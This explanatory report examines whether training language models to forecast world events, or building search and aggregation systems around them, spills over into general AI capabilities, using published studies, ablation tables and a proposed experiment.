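The first 1 is a reward for accuracy. The rest is a version of the Brier score that runs from −1 to 1, with higher scores better. Suppose three of the eight answers correctly name Ukraine's next prime minister and state a probability of 30%, while the other five name someone else and state 60%. The right answers score 1.51 each and the wrong ones −0.36, for an average of 0.34. Training then makes answers like the first three more likely because they scored above the average.

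If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p + 2pq − q². This is highest when q equals p, so reporting confidence honestly maximizes the expected reward, as it does under the ordinary Brier score. The accuracy reward matters most on hard questions. For a well-calibrated answer with a 10% chance of being right, the expected reward from the Brier part is only 0.01, hardly better than the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. The accuracy reward raises this to 0.11. Adding it cut the share of "Unknown" answers from about 40% to about 4%.

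The choice of reward also affects the balance between safety and capabilities. Rewarding only accuracy made the model so overconfident that its Brier score was negative, worse than if it had given every answer a probability of zero. Rewarding only the Brier score produced good calibration and a smaller gain in accuracy. A safety team that wanted to avoid spillover into general capabilities might use the Brier reward alone and accept somewhat less accurate forecasts.

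The final run went through the questions five times and took about 1,000 hours of computing on H100s, Nvidia chips widely used to train AI models. Eight of these chips would take a little over five days. Preliminary experiments brought the total to about 20,000 hours. Creating the questions cost about $3,000.

The training improved forecasting. On 302 new questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model about 15 times its size, and answered more questions correctly than a Qwen3 model almost 30 times its size. The questions came from five news outlets not used for the training questions, so the result does not just reflect familiarity with particular newspapers. But on 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus, GPT-OSS-120B still did much better.

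### Results on general tests

Chandak and colleagues then evaluated the model, without giving it any news articles, on three tests unrelated to forecasting. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, GPQA-Diamond covers graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro is a difficult exam in many subjects. Calibration improved on all three. An earlier version of the paper, which used a dataset called NewsCast, also reported fewer false answers on SimpleQA. The version for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, is retitled *Curating the Future* and repeats the claim that better calibration carries over to unrelated tests.

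This kind of transfer is plausible because the reward encourages the model to match its confidence to its chance of being right, which is useful on any question. But the model may have only learned to lower its confidence on everything. That would improve calibration wherever the model had been overconfident, as it may have been on all three tests, which are difficult for a model of this size. An easy test would help separate the two explanations, because a model that had only become more cautious would be underconfident on it, while one that could judge its own answers would be confident and right.

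The researchers also compared accuracy on general benchmarks before and after training, in an appendix chart. But they claim transfer only for calibration, and neither their abstract nor their conclusion mentions greater accuracy outside forecasting. They hope that training on forecasting will improve general abilities, so they would have had good reason to emphasise a clear gain. This omission suggests, though only indirectly, that accuracy did not improve much.

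Small changes in accuracy would be hard to interpret anyway. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions. If a model answers 60% of them correctly, the standard error, a measure of how much the score varies by chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 198) = 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. A two-point gain could easily be luck. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, which reduces the standard error to less than half a point. Even a reliable gain on MMLU-Pro would not show that forecasting caused it, because another thousand hours of reinforcement learning on some other subject might have done the same.

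OpenForecaster is also an imperfect test of geopolitical forecasting. Its training questions cover sport, crime, entertainment and local news as well as world politics, and 44% of the source articles came from *Forbes*. Any spillover might therefore be larger than training on geopolitical questions alone would produce.

### Transfer between kinds of forecasting question

If forecasting practice builds a general skill at predicting events, a model trained on yes/no questions should also improve at open-ended ones. Chandak and colleagues tested this by training copies of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 questions each. The yes/no questions came from Manifold, a prediction market, and the open-ended ones from *Forbes* articles.

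| Training questions | Brier score on open-ended questions (−1 to 1, higher is better) | Effect on Metaculus yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.009 | Not applicable |
| 20,000 yes/no | 0.004 | Improved |
| 20,000 open-ended | 0.086 | No improvement |
| 10,000 of each | 0.065 | Improved |

Open-ended training also raised accuracy on open-ended questions from 19.3% to 22.4%. But each kind of training did little or nothing to improve accuracy on the other kind of question, even though both kinds require knowing about the world and weighing evidence. Much of the improvement therefore seems specific to the type of question.

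For example, a model can improve at yes/no questions by learning how often the answer is yes. In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post for Thinking Machines, the forecasting company Mantic reports that 18.8% of the questions in one Metaculus tournament resolved as yes, and that giving that probability to every question in the next tournament would have scored 22.3. On this scale, answering 50% to everything scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. A model that had learned only this would be no better at predicting who will become prime minister or at mathematics.

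The two sets of questions differed in more than their format, which weakens the comparison. The Manifold questions covered the previous five years, so Qwen3-8B had probably read about many of the outcomes and could recall them instead of practising prediction. Training on yes/no questions also rewards more lucky guesses. These problems might explain why yes/no training helped so little with open-ended questions, but not why open-ended training failed to help with yes/no ones.

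In tests, logical consistency also improved unevenly. If a model gives a treaty a 70% chance of being signed by a certain date, it should give a 30% chance that the treaty won't be signed by then. The researchers checked ten such rules on questions about events up to 2028. They measured contradictions by the profit a bettor could guarantee from them and by a statistical comparison with ordinary noise in the forecasts. In the table, a negative number means fewer or smaller contradictions after training.

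| Rule | Change in guaranteed profit | Change in statistical measure |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that two events both happen fits their separate chances | −75% | −42% |
| If one event implies another, the second is at least as likely | −67% | −39% |
| Rewording a question leaves its probability unchanged | −33% | −17% |
| The chance that at least one of two events happens fits their separate chances | −12% | +28% |
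| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | +46% | +37% |
| All ten rules | −15% | −4% |

The paper's main text gives much larger overall improvements, of 44% and 19%. The smaller figures are more credible because they match the averages of the ten separate results and also appear in the researchers' announcement, *OpenForecaster*.

Training made the model worse at following the simplest rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. This would be surprising if the model had gained a better general grasp of probability. One possible reason for the decline is that 96% of its training questions required one answer and its probability, so the model had little practice estimating the probabilities of both an event and its opposite.

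### How much the training exercises reasoning

Some people hope that training on forecasting will broaden the reasoning that models learn from mathematics and programming. The forum post *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* argues that reinforcement learning stopped being a general method when developers limited it to short, self-contained tasks like these. Forecasting could help only if the training rewards better reasoning, and experiments with other forecasting models give some reason to doubt that it does.

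Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied models that the company Eternis had trained to forecast. They compared the larger model's usual answers, given after written reasoning, with those it gave when made to skip the reasoning. The answers matched on 67% of the test questions, and the model's confidence was almost identical. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the most likely answer after reasoning was right in only 4% of cases.

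They also found that the smaller Eternis model answered 86% to 94% of questions correctly when the news passages mentioned the correct answer, but only about 30% when they didn't. This may be partly because newspapers discuss likely outcomes more often than unlikely ones. But the gap suggests that the model succeeded largely by picking a plausible answer from the articles, which requires careful reading more than long chains of inference.

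If reasoning hardly changes a model's forecasts, rewarding accurate forecasts will do little to improve its reasoning. We should then expect little benefit in mathematics, where reaching an answer usually takes several steps. But the result may not apply to all forecasting. The questions required short answers, and reasoning might help more when a model has to work out how one crisis could set off another.

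### What other training projects measured

Other teams have also improved forecasts through training. Benjamin Turtel and colleagues published two papers in 2025 on training with yes/no questions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a model with 14 billion weights, small by current standards, on more than 100,000 events in sequence and tested it on 1,265 questions from Polymarket. According to the published version, *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, the model was at least as accurate as OpenAI's o1 and better calibrated. Levy's *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) also uses GRPO.

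Mantic's results show that the benefit extends to larger models. Thinking Machines reports that reinforcement learning raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with the best general models. A forecaster using only the base rate could score 22.3, so the model's lead over that baseline grew from 16.3 points to 23.5.

| Trained model | Main result on forecasting | Main result on tests unrelated to forecasting |
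|---|---|---|
| OpenForecaster, 8 billion weights | Better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B on new open-ended questions | Better calibration on three tests |
| Turtel and colleagues' model, 14 billion | As accurate as o1 or better, with better calibration | None |
| Mantic's version of GPT-OSS-120B | 45.8 on Metaculus questions, up from 38.6 | None |

Only Chandak and colleagues put general benchmarks among their main results. The other teams wanted better forecasts and had no particular reason to look for side effects, so their results show how well training improves forecasting but provide little evidence about whether it improves other abilities.

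Sarfati and colleagues came close to testing whether training a model to forecast improves its other abilities. They measured how well Qwen3-8B could tell its right answers from its wrong ones in mathematics competitions, then did the same for a version trained on mathematics. They left out the smaller Eternis forecaster, which is also based on Qwen3-8B. Including it would have tested the question directly, though in a limited way.

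Training on forecasts does not guarantee good calibration, even in forecasting. The Eternis model assigned its answers an average probability of about 50%, but only about 37% were right. When it assigned a probability of 93%, it was right 70% of the time.

OpenForecaster's better calibration in science may have come from the reward used to train it and had little to do with predicting events. Chandak and colleagues used the same Brier reward that Damani, Puri and colleagues had used in 2025 to train models on short-answer questions outside forecasting. Most training on mathematics gives a confident mistake and a cautious one the same reward, so a model can become more accurate and more overconfident at once. Damani and colleagues added a Brier score so that a confident mistake would receive a lower reward than a cautious one.

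### Whether better calibration is spillover

Hendrycks and Mazeika favour work on calibration over work on accuracy. By that standard, a forecasting model has improved if its stated confidence better matches how often it is right, even if its knowledge of science has not grown.

Calibration can still make a model more useful. A well-calibrated AI agent can identify its doubtful conclusions and check them before acting, and a company may trust it with more valuable work. Chandak and colleagues suggest a simple rule in which the model answers "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below 10%. If better calibration lets machines do more on their own, it could speed up the use of AI even if exam scores don't change.

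The size of this effect depends on whether the model assigns higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones, which calibration alone does not show. A model that gets 40 of 100 exam questions right is perfectly calibrated if it assigns 40% confidence to every answer, but those numbers do not help a user decide which answers to check. If it instead assigns 70% to 50 answers, of which 35 are right, and 10% to the other 50, of which 5 are right, it is just as well calibrated and accurate. But a user can now discard the 10% answers and be left with 35 right answers out of 50.

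Discrimination is how well a model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. It can get worse while calibration improves, as one of Chandak and colleagues' experiments shows. Before the reinforcement learning, they had Qwen3-8B imitate forecasts by Grok-3-Mini, another company's model. The resulting model was more accurate than OpenForecaster and almost perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score was slightly worse. That is possible only if its discrimination was worse.

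Sarfati and colleagues also found that calibration can improve without any new knowledge. They trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate whether the Eternis forecaster's answers were right. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the probe assigned the right one a higher probability of being correct about 76% of the time, the same rate as the model's own stated probabilities. But the probe's calibration error was 4.4%, compared with 9.3% for the stated probabilities.

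The method also worked on GLM-4.7-Flash, a general model whose weights the researchers left unchanged. The model's stated probabilities had a calibration error of 28.7%, compared with 5.4% for the probe. Much of the information needed for well-calibrated confidence therefore seems to be in these models already. Training a model to state this information makes it easier to use, which is a smaller change than teaching the model something about the world.

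Better calibration alone should not count as spillover in the sense that worries safety researchers. If training on forecasts also made a model better at telling which of its answers in law or programming were right, that would be closer to a general capability, because it would help an agent find and correct its own mistakes. Chandak and colleagues' claim about general tests concerns calibration, so it doesn't establish whether this happened.

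### An experiment to measure spillover

A better experiment would train copies of the same model on different subjects, with the same method and the same amount of computing, then compare them on tests that none of the copies had trained for. Four subjects would be enough to separate the main explanations:

- Geopolitical forecasting, which is what safety researchers want to improve.
- Forecasting on every subject in the news, to find out whether variety increases spillover.
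- Factual questions about the past, with the same reward for accuracy and calibration. If this training improves calibration in science just as much, the reward is responsible and prediction is not.
- Mathematics, which AI companies already use to improve reasoning. This would show how large a side effect ordinary training has.

The factual questions would have to be about as difficult as the forecasts. GRPO trains a model on differences between its answers to the same question, so the model learns almost nothing from questions it always gets right. The forecasting questions would be too easy to reuse if the model could read the article that contains the answer, since Qwen3-32B gets about 95% of OpenForecaster's training questions right that way.

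Training on a narrow range of forecasting questions might limit spillover. *OpenForecaster* notes that 81% of the questions on Prophet Arena are about sport, and predicts that a model trained on them would mostly learn rules of thumb about sport. Training only on geopolitics might likewise teach rules of thumb about ceasefires and coalition talks.

Suppose the original model scores 60% on a mathematics test, the copy trained on geopolitical forecasts scores 62%, and the copy trained on factual questions scores 61.5%. Training on forecasts raised the score by two percentage points, which matters to a team deciding whether to train and release such a model. Only half a point of that gain comes from forecasting itself, which is the relevant figure for the argument about whether prediction is general intelligence.

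The tests should cover mathematics, programming, science, reading and long tasks that require planning, and include enough questions to detect a change of about one percentage point. The researchers should report accuracy, calibration and discrimination separately. They would also need to decide in advance how much improvement counts as spillover. Otherwise, each side could cite only the few results, out of dozens, that support its view.

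The starting model could also affect the answer. Qwen3-8B had already had extensive training in reasoning, so forecasting may have had little to add. Llama-3.1-8B, which had not had reinforcement learning for reasoning, improved much more when trained on Chandak and colleagues' questions. Its forecasting accuracy rose by 25 percentage points, passing that of the Qwen3 model almost 30 times its size. If training on forecasts improves general reasoning at all, the effect should be easiest to detect in a model like this. But a gain in such a model would be weaker evidence about the strongest current models, which have had far more training in reasoning.

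The computing required would be modest for a research institute. If each run took 1,000 hours of computing, like OpenForecaster's, training an eight-billion-weight model three times on each of the four subjects would take 12,000 hours. Chandak and colleagues used more than that on OpenForecaster and its preliminary experiments. Adding models with 4 billion and 32 billion weights would bring the total to about 66,000 hours, if computing time rises in proportion to model size. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *OpenForecaster* (2026), the researchers released their code in January 2026 under a licence that lets others use and change it freely.

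A finding of no spillover would apply only to training on about this scale. In Chandak and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.1-8B, forecasts were still improving when the training questions ran out, so more data would probably help further. Side effects too small to detect after 50,000 questions might become clear after five million. Researchers could look for early signs by testing the models after 5,000, 15,000 and 50,000 questions. Larger projects would look safer too if forecasting kept improving while the other scores stayed flat, but the case for avoiding this kind of training would be much stronger if those scores also rose.

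## Can forecasts be improved by building around a fixed model?

Developers can make a language model's forecasts more accurate by building a system around it without changing its weights, as Zou and colleagues hoped. Two research teams lowered Brier scores by about a tenth through better searches, repeated forecasts and, in one case, a statistical correction. But other developers can reuse some parts of such a system for quite different tasks, and its outputs can become training data for a later model.

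### From a question to a probability

A typical forecasting system breaks the question into parts, searches for news, makes several forecasts, combines them and corrects the result. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4.

A model that searches directly for news about an election tends to look for polls, so Halawi and colleagues also had it split the question into smaller ones. This led to searches about campaign finances, the economy and world events. A cheaper model rated each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, then summarised the most relevant ones. The forecasting model read up to 15 summaries, listed reasons the event might or might not happen, weighed them, and checked whether its probability was too high or too low.

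Newer systems let the model decide what to search for next. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the investment firm Bridgewater. For example, if the model reads that a party has left a governing coalition, it can then search for how many seats the coalition still holds. The system researches each question ten times, starting afresh each time.

Separate attempts at the same question can produce very different forecasts. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) gives the example of whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the change. Five attempts averaged 57%, but one gave only 28% because the model had worked out that the site used fixed map images that someone would have to edit by hand. The name did not appear, so that attempt was the most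 accurate, but nobody could have known in advance which one to trust.

Averaging several attempts at a forecast avoids having to choose between them. Suppose one attempt gives 50% and another gives 90%, for an average of 70%. If the event happens, the two attempts score 0.25 and 0.01 on the 0-to-1 Brier scale, where lower is better. Their average score is 0.13, while the 70% forecast scores 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the two attempts score 0.53 on average and the 70% forecast scores 0.49. Either way, the combined forecast improves on the attempts' average score by 0.04, and the benefit grows as the attempts disagree more.

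Some systems average log-odds instead of percentages. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is 0 for 50%, 0.41 for 60% and 0.85 for 70%. For three forecasts of 60%, 70% and 70%, the average is

(0.41 + 0.85 + 0.85) ÷ 3 = 0.70,

which converts back to about 67%.

The final correction moves the forecast away from 50%. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 gives 1.05, or about 74%.

| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
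|---|---|---|
| 67%, before correction | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 74%, after correction | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The correction improves the score by 0.04 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.10 if it doesn't, so it helps on average only if events like this one happen more than about 70% of the time.

Moving a model's forecasts further from 50% might improve them, for two reasons. Language models tend to hedge, so a model may give 60% to an event that deserves 85%. Alur and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback causes this. A model may also find different evidence on separate attempts at the same question, and several independent reasons to expect a coup justify more confidence than any one alone. This second reason is weaker when the model reads much the same articles each time.

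None of these steps changes the model's weights.

### How much each step adds

Researchers measure a component's contribution with an ablation, in which they remove or replace one part and keep everything else the same. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses this condition for statistical forecasting. If a team removes the language model and also changes the data preparation, it can't tell what the language model contributed.

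Halawi and colleagues tested theirs on 914 questions that opened after the model's training data ended.

| Forecaster | Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.208 |
| The system without news or fine-tuning | 0.206 |
| The system with news but no fine-tuning | 0.186 |
| The full system, with fine-tuning | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |

News accounted for most of the improvement, while better instructions made almost no difference. Engineering alone closed more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and the crowd. The last 0.007 of the improvement came from fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights.

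Alur and colleagues' ablations used 498 questions from ForecastBench.

| Component | Brier score without it | Brier score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Search directed by the model | 0.1230 | 0.1140 |
| Averaging ten forecasts instead of using one | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
| A supervisor instead of a plain average | 0.1140 | 0.1125 |
| Statistical correction of the average | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.1221 by itself and the whole system scored 0.1076, a 12% improvement (lower scores are better). Leakage could have inflated the benefit of search, though the researchers estimated that this effect was very small.

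In a live test, where leakage was impossible, search made a much bigger difference. On 64 prediction-market questions, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it (lower is better). The score without search is worse than answering 50% every time, so the model must often have been confidently wrong.

Earlier studies found little or no benefit from search, and Alur and colleagues offer two explanations. First, those studies mostly used a fixed set of queries, and the weakest search of this kind barely helped in the team's own tests either. Second, the studies often gave the model market prices, which already reflect the news. On 76 market questions, a model with neither prices nor search scored 0.116. Prices alone improved the score to 0.103, search alone to 0.085, and both together to 0.075.

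The supervisor is another run of the model that reads all ten attempts, identifies where they disagree, and searches for facts that could settle the disagreements. Its forecast replaces the average only if it reports high confidence. A supervisor that could not search gave too much weight to unusual forecasts and scored 0.1168, worse than a plain average.

The evidence for supervisors is weak even when they can search. Alur and colleagues report the same score, 0.1076, for the corrected average and the complete system, so it is unclear whether the supervisor adds anything once the forecasts are corrected. Murphy tried a similar supervisor in preliminary tests and found it worse than averaging.

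Results on statistical correction are also mixed. Metaculus found that correcting bots' forecasts improved their Brier scores on yes/no questions by 0.016. But Halawi and colleagues' system was already well calibrated and gained nothing from correction, and Murphy found no clear gain with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best multiplier may differ between sets of questions. Alur and colleagues used a fixed multiplier of about 1.73 from earlier theoretical work, and scored worse (0.1104) when they instead fitted the correction to Halawi and colleagues' questions.

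Murphy's main experiment tested a kind of memory, a short summary that the model updated after each search. The summary contained the model's current probability, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. Murphy added it to three models without changing the rest of the system. The scores use the Brier Index, on which higher is better.

| Model | Score without the summary | Change with the summary |
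|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 |

The gains for the Gemini models are statistically clear, while the small loss for GPT-5.4 could be chance. Murphy doesn't know why the models differ, but separate attempts by the Gemini models agreed much more closely when they kept a summary, and those by GPT-5.4 did not. A component can help one model and be useless to another, so developers can't assume that a gain will carry over when they change models.

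In an earlier test, the summary appeared to help another model, Kimi K2.5, far more, but much of the apparent gain in forecasting skill came from the model submitting forecasts more often. Without the summary, it submitted a forecast on only 6% of market questions, and the system entered 50% for the rest.

Researchers have also tried to make the reasoning more formal. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that records a base rate, lists the circumstances that should raise or lower it, and combines them as odds. If a fifth of similar governments fell within a year, the starting odds are 1 to 4. A corruption scandal that doubles the odds makes them 2 to 4, a probability of 33%. People can check each step after the outcome is known.

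This transparency may reduce accuracy. Murphy had a model rate how typical each piece of evidence would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, then updated the probability with Bayes' rule. The best version of this method scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, compared with 70.4 when the model estimated the new probability directly.

In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, which compared bots from many developers, the top five systems beat simple bots based on the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. The best general models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that a good system raises scores by about as much as nine months of progress in models. Such differences became visible only after most entrants had switched to the strongest models.

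A survey of 39 of the bots' makers suggests what set the winners apart:

- Winners typically used a model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 times for other entrants.
- They drew on an average of 1.75 sources of research, compared with 1.00.
- About a third looked up similar questions that had already been settled, which none of the other entrants did.
- Among the winners, those who calculated base rates carefully or avoided extreme probabilities tended to score higher.

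These are only correlations, and a careful developer might do all these things but win for some other reason. The hours developers reported spending on their bots were almost unrelated to their scores.

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, compared its best system, which combines the work of several agents, with a research agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the company's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, says that general models still struggle to understand people's motives. For example, a model might miss that a president needs a bill passed before a conference to save face. If a better system corrects such mistakes, engineering can improve political judgement as well as fact-finding. But FutureSearch does not disclose how its system works, so outsiders cannot run ablations to find out which part is responsible for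 any improvement.

### FiveThirtyNine and the superhuman claim

In 2024, the Center for AI Safety's forecasting bot, FiveThirtyNine, seemed to show that very simple engineering was enough for a model to match a human crowd. Its developers added only search and instructions to GPT-4o, and in the instructions they told the model that it was superhuman at forecasting. Phan and colleagues reported that the bot was right on 87.7% of 177 Metaculus questions, compared with 87.0% for the human crowd. They argued that a crowd usually forecasts better than any one person, so a bot that matched a crowd was superhuman.

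The difference of 0.7 percentage points amounts to about one question, so the result shows at most that the bot and the crowd were similarly accurate. Counting right answers also ignores how confident each forecast was. On the Brier score, which accounts for confidence and is better when lower, Metaculus notes that the bot scored 0.0999 and the crowd 0.0952. The bot took the lead only after its makers applied a statistical correction that lowered its score to 0.0934. They did not correct the crowd's forecasts in the same way.

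That comparison was unfair because the same correction can improve human forecasts. Alur and colleagues tried it on superforecasters' predictions and found that the best multiplier was 1.72, almost the same as the one they had used for their machine.

The failed replication and the suspected leakage in the bot's search weakened the claim further. Phan and colleagues also acknowledged that the bot did poorly on recent events, assumed Joe Biden was still running for president unless it found an article that said otherwise, and gave a probability even when a question made no sense. They maintained that a system could be superhuman overall and still fail in particular ways, as image-recognition programs do.

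FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* criticised this announcement and three other papers from 2024, including the one by Halawi and colleagues. Another, *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (2024), claimed that a small group of agents with search and other tools could match human forecasters without fine-tuning. FutureSearch argued that such papers did not "communicate their results carefully enough" and misled the public. It also disclosed a conflict of interest, because a simple bot that could match the best human forecasters would make much of FutureSearch's work obsolete.

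FiveThirtyNine is therefore poor evidence that engineering around a model can produce superhuman forecasts. The later ablations are better evidence for the more modest claim that such engineering can improve on the forecasts the model makes alone.

### Systems with little or no language model

Some engineering improves forecasts without using a language model, so it cannot directly improve one. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes SAGE, a system whose machine component used ordinary statistics. SAGE competed in an IARPA programme to combine human and machine forecasts, and 1,085 people used it to forecast 398 questions over eight months.

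About 45% of the questions depended on a single series of numbers, such as the price of petrol in Nairobi. For these, SAGE displayed a forecast from ARIMA, a long-established method that predicts a series from its past values. Simple methods like this usually beat more complex ones, partly because new questions could arrive with only a few hours' notice.

The combined system was more accurate than one that used only human forecasts. The researchers also randomly assigned users to see either past data alone or past data with the machine's forecast. Among skilled forecasters, those who saw the machine's forecast did better.

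*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) tested whether machine learning could improve on a simple formula for combining human forecasts. The data were 694,442 forecasts on 303 questions from the Good Judgment Project. The formula gives more weight to people with good records and to those who update often, and ignores the oldest 28% of forecasts on each question. It then moves the result away from 50%, using the same method and multiplier (1.5) as in the example above.

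Martin compared the formula with Bayesian networks, which represent how several variables depend on one another. The formula did better, giving a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't in 98.5% of random comparisons. This result must come from how the formula weights people, because the final correction never changes which of two forecasts is higher. Martin suspects the networks lost information by sorting precise numbers into a few broad categories.

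Combining human and language model forecasts can also make them more accurate. Halawi and colleagues combined their system's forecasts with the human crowd's, giving the crowd four times as much weight, and got a Brier score of 0.146, compared with 0.149 for the crowd alone. Alur and colleagues found a larger gain on a harder set of market questions. Their system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, but a combination with about a third of the weight on the system scored 0.106. A safety team could pursue this improvement with any existing model.

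### Which parts other developers can reuse

The components differ greatly in how useful they are for other tasks.

| Component | Use in forecasting | Likely use elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for underconfidence | Moves 67% to 74% | Very little |
| Weighting people by their record | Gives good forecasters more influence | Other repeated judgements with clear outcomes |
| Averaging several attempts | Reduces the effect of unlucky errors | Numerical estimates, but not essays or programs |
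| Splitting up a question | Finds a wider range of news | Research and planning |
| Search agent | Establishes the current facts | Law, medicine, business and science |
| Running summary | Keeps track of evidence | Any long task |
| Supervisor that checks facts | Settles disagreements between attempts | Checking reports and other agents' work |

Correcting for underconfidence could make an overconfident model's forecasts worse. For example, only 70% of the Eternis model's 93% forecasts were right, and multiplying its log-odds by 1.5 would have raised those forecasts to 98%.

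Search is at the other extreme. Schwarz estimates that more than 80% of the work in forecasting is research on facts about the present. FutureSearch's first system often failed because it misunderstood the current state of the war in Ukraine or of COVID-19. The company therefore began to study online research in its own right and created Deep Research Bench, which tests how well AI agents do it. Developers who want agents to write market reports or review medical studies can learn from such a test. Here, work on forecasting clearly produced something of general use, although Schwarz is describing his own company's achievements.

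Memory and planning methods built for forecasting also address problems that arise in other tasks. Murphy introduced the running summary because models can lose track of what matters as search results accumulate, which also happens to agents that write software or investigate faults. Cai, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastAgentSearch*, propose a system that would choose suitable agents for each geopolitical question from a large collection of specialised ones. A question about Saudi Arabia might call for agents that know about oil markets, religion and US policy. They have not yet tested the design. They present it as a form of agent search, a problem that also arises when a company has hundreds of agents for different jobs.

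So far, forecasting researchers seem to have borrowed more of these general methods than they have contributed. Murphy's system uses a standard loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and taking actions. Alur and colleagues paid for commercial search services. Schwarz says FutureSearch generally follows the same trends as developers of coding agents.

A safety team can use an existing search agent without adding to general capabilities, just as it can use an existing model. But it is likely to advance those capabilities if it builds a better agent and publishes how it works. Avoiding this would mean giving up accuracy, because search improved the AIA system's score by 0.0090 and statistical correction improved it by only 0.0064. Some improvements to search, though, would be of little use outside forecasting. For example, forecasters who test their systems on past events need to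 block every article published after a certain date, which a lawyer or doctor would rarely want to do.

Halawi, Alur, Murphy and their colleagues reported results only on forecasting questions, so they did not measure this spillover. A direct test would compare the same model's answers to research questions in law and medicine when it uses an ordinary search agent and when it uses one developed for forecasting.

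### When a system's outputs become training data

The system and the model stop being separate once someone trains a model on the system's output. Halawi and colleagues did this in 2024. They ran their system many times on old questions and collected 73,632 forecasts with written reasoning. They kept the 13,253 that were more accurate than the human crowd's forecasts without differing too much from them, and fine-tuned GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent.

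Before the fine-tuning, the model needed detailed instructions to consider both sides and check its confidence. Afterwards it received only the question and the articles, because it had learned how to reason about them from the examples. The fine-tuning had moved part of the system into the model's weights. Halawi and colleagues also suggested repeating the process, with each new model producing the examples for the next.

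Fine-tuning produced only a small gain, but it did not require the stronger model. A system using only the older GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on all the selected examples, scored 0.183, about as good as the 0.186 from the stronger GPT-4 without fine-tuning. The paper does not report whether either model also improved at other kinds of reasoning.

Newer work gives developers more reasons to combine engineering with training. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) provides simulated past periods in which an agent can search and forecast as if the outcomes were still unknown. Developers can use them to test a fixed model or train a new one. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a system revises forecasts that contradict one another. With an ordinary GPT-5.1 as the reviser, the Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.143, and errors in sets of probabilities that should add up to 100% fell by 19%. With a fine-tuned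 reviser that saw ten forecasts of the same question, the Brier score fell to 0.138 and those errors fell by 57%. The two revisers read different material, so the comparison is not exact, but the results could still tempt developers to train.

Schwarz suggests that AI companies may want such data too, since world events keep producing new questions. He would not describe what the leading companies are doing, because he has signed confidentiality agreements with several of them.

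What a model learns from a forecasting system depends on which of the system's outputs a developer trains it on. Training on corrected probabilities alone might teach it only to hedge less. A full record of a successful forecast also contains the searches the model made, the reports it rejected and the reasons it changed its forecast, and training on thousands of these records could make it better at research on any subject. A safety team that publishes its probabilities but keeps those records private gives other developers much less to train on, though it also makes its forecasts harder for outsiders to check.

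## Is the spillover large enough to matter?

Even if forecasting research makes AI more capable in general, the effect may be tiny compared with the progress AI companies make anyway. People who take this view also expect better forecasts to make the world safer, so they want safety researchers to build forecasting tools sooner. Their case is fairly strong for small teams that use existing models, and weaker for teams that publish training methods a large company could copy. In both cases, it depends on a safety benefit that nobody has measured.

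### The case for speeding up forecasting

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) makes the fullest version of this case. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society can prepare for very capable AI, recommends building AI forecasting systems, along with tools for fact-checking, negotiation and safety research. General progress in AI will make these tools possible, but someone still has to build them and persuade institutions to use them. Extra effort might bring the most profitable tools forward by only weeks or months. For tools that companies have less reason to build, Forethought thinks the gain could be many months or even years.

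A few months could matter a great deal when AI is improving quickly. Suppose a new AI weapon will be ready in March, but a system that can forecast how rival countries will respond to it won't be ready until June. Finishing the forecasting system four months earlier, in February, would give leaders its forecasts before they had to decide whether to deploy the weapon.

This is an example of differential technological development, which means speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. Forethought prefers speeding up helpful tools to slowing down dangerous ones, partly because a team can build a tool without anyone else's agreement. A developer who holds back may leave the work to a competitor. Asking safety researchers to avoid forecasting has the same problem, since others would continue without them.

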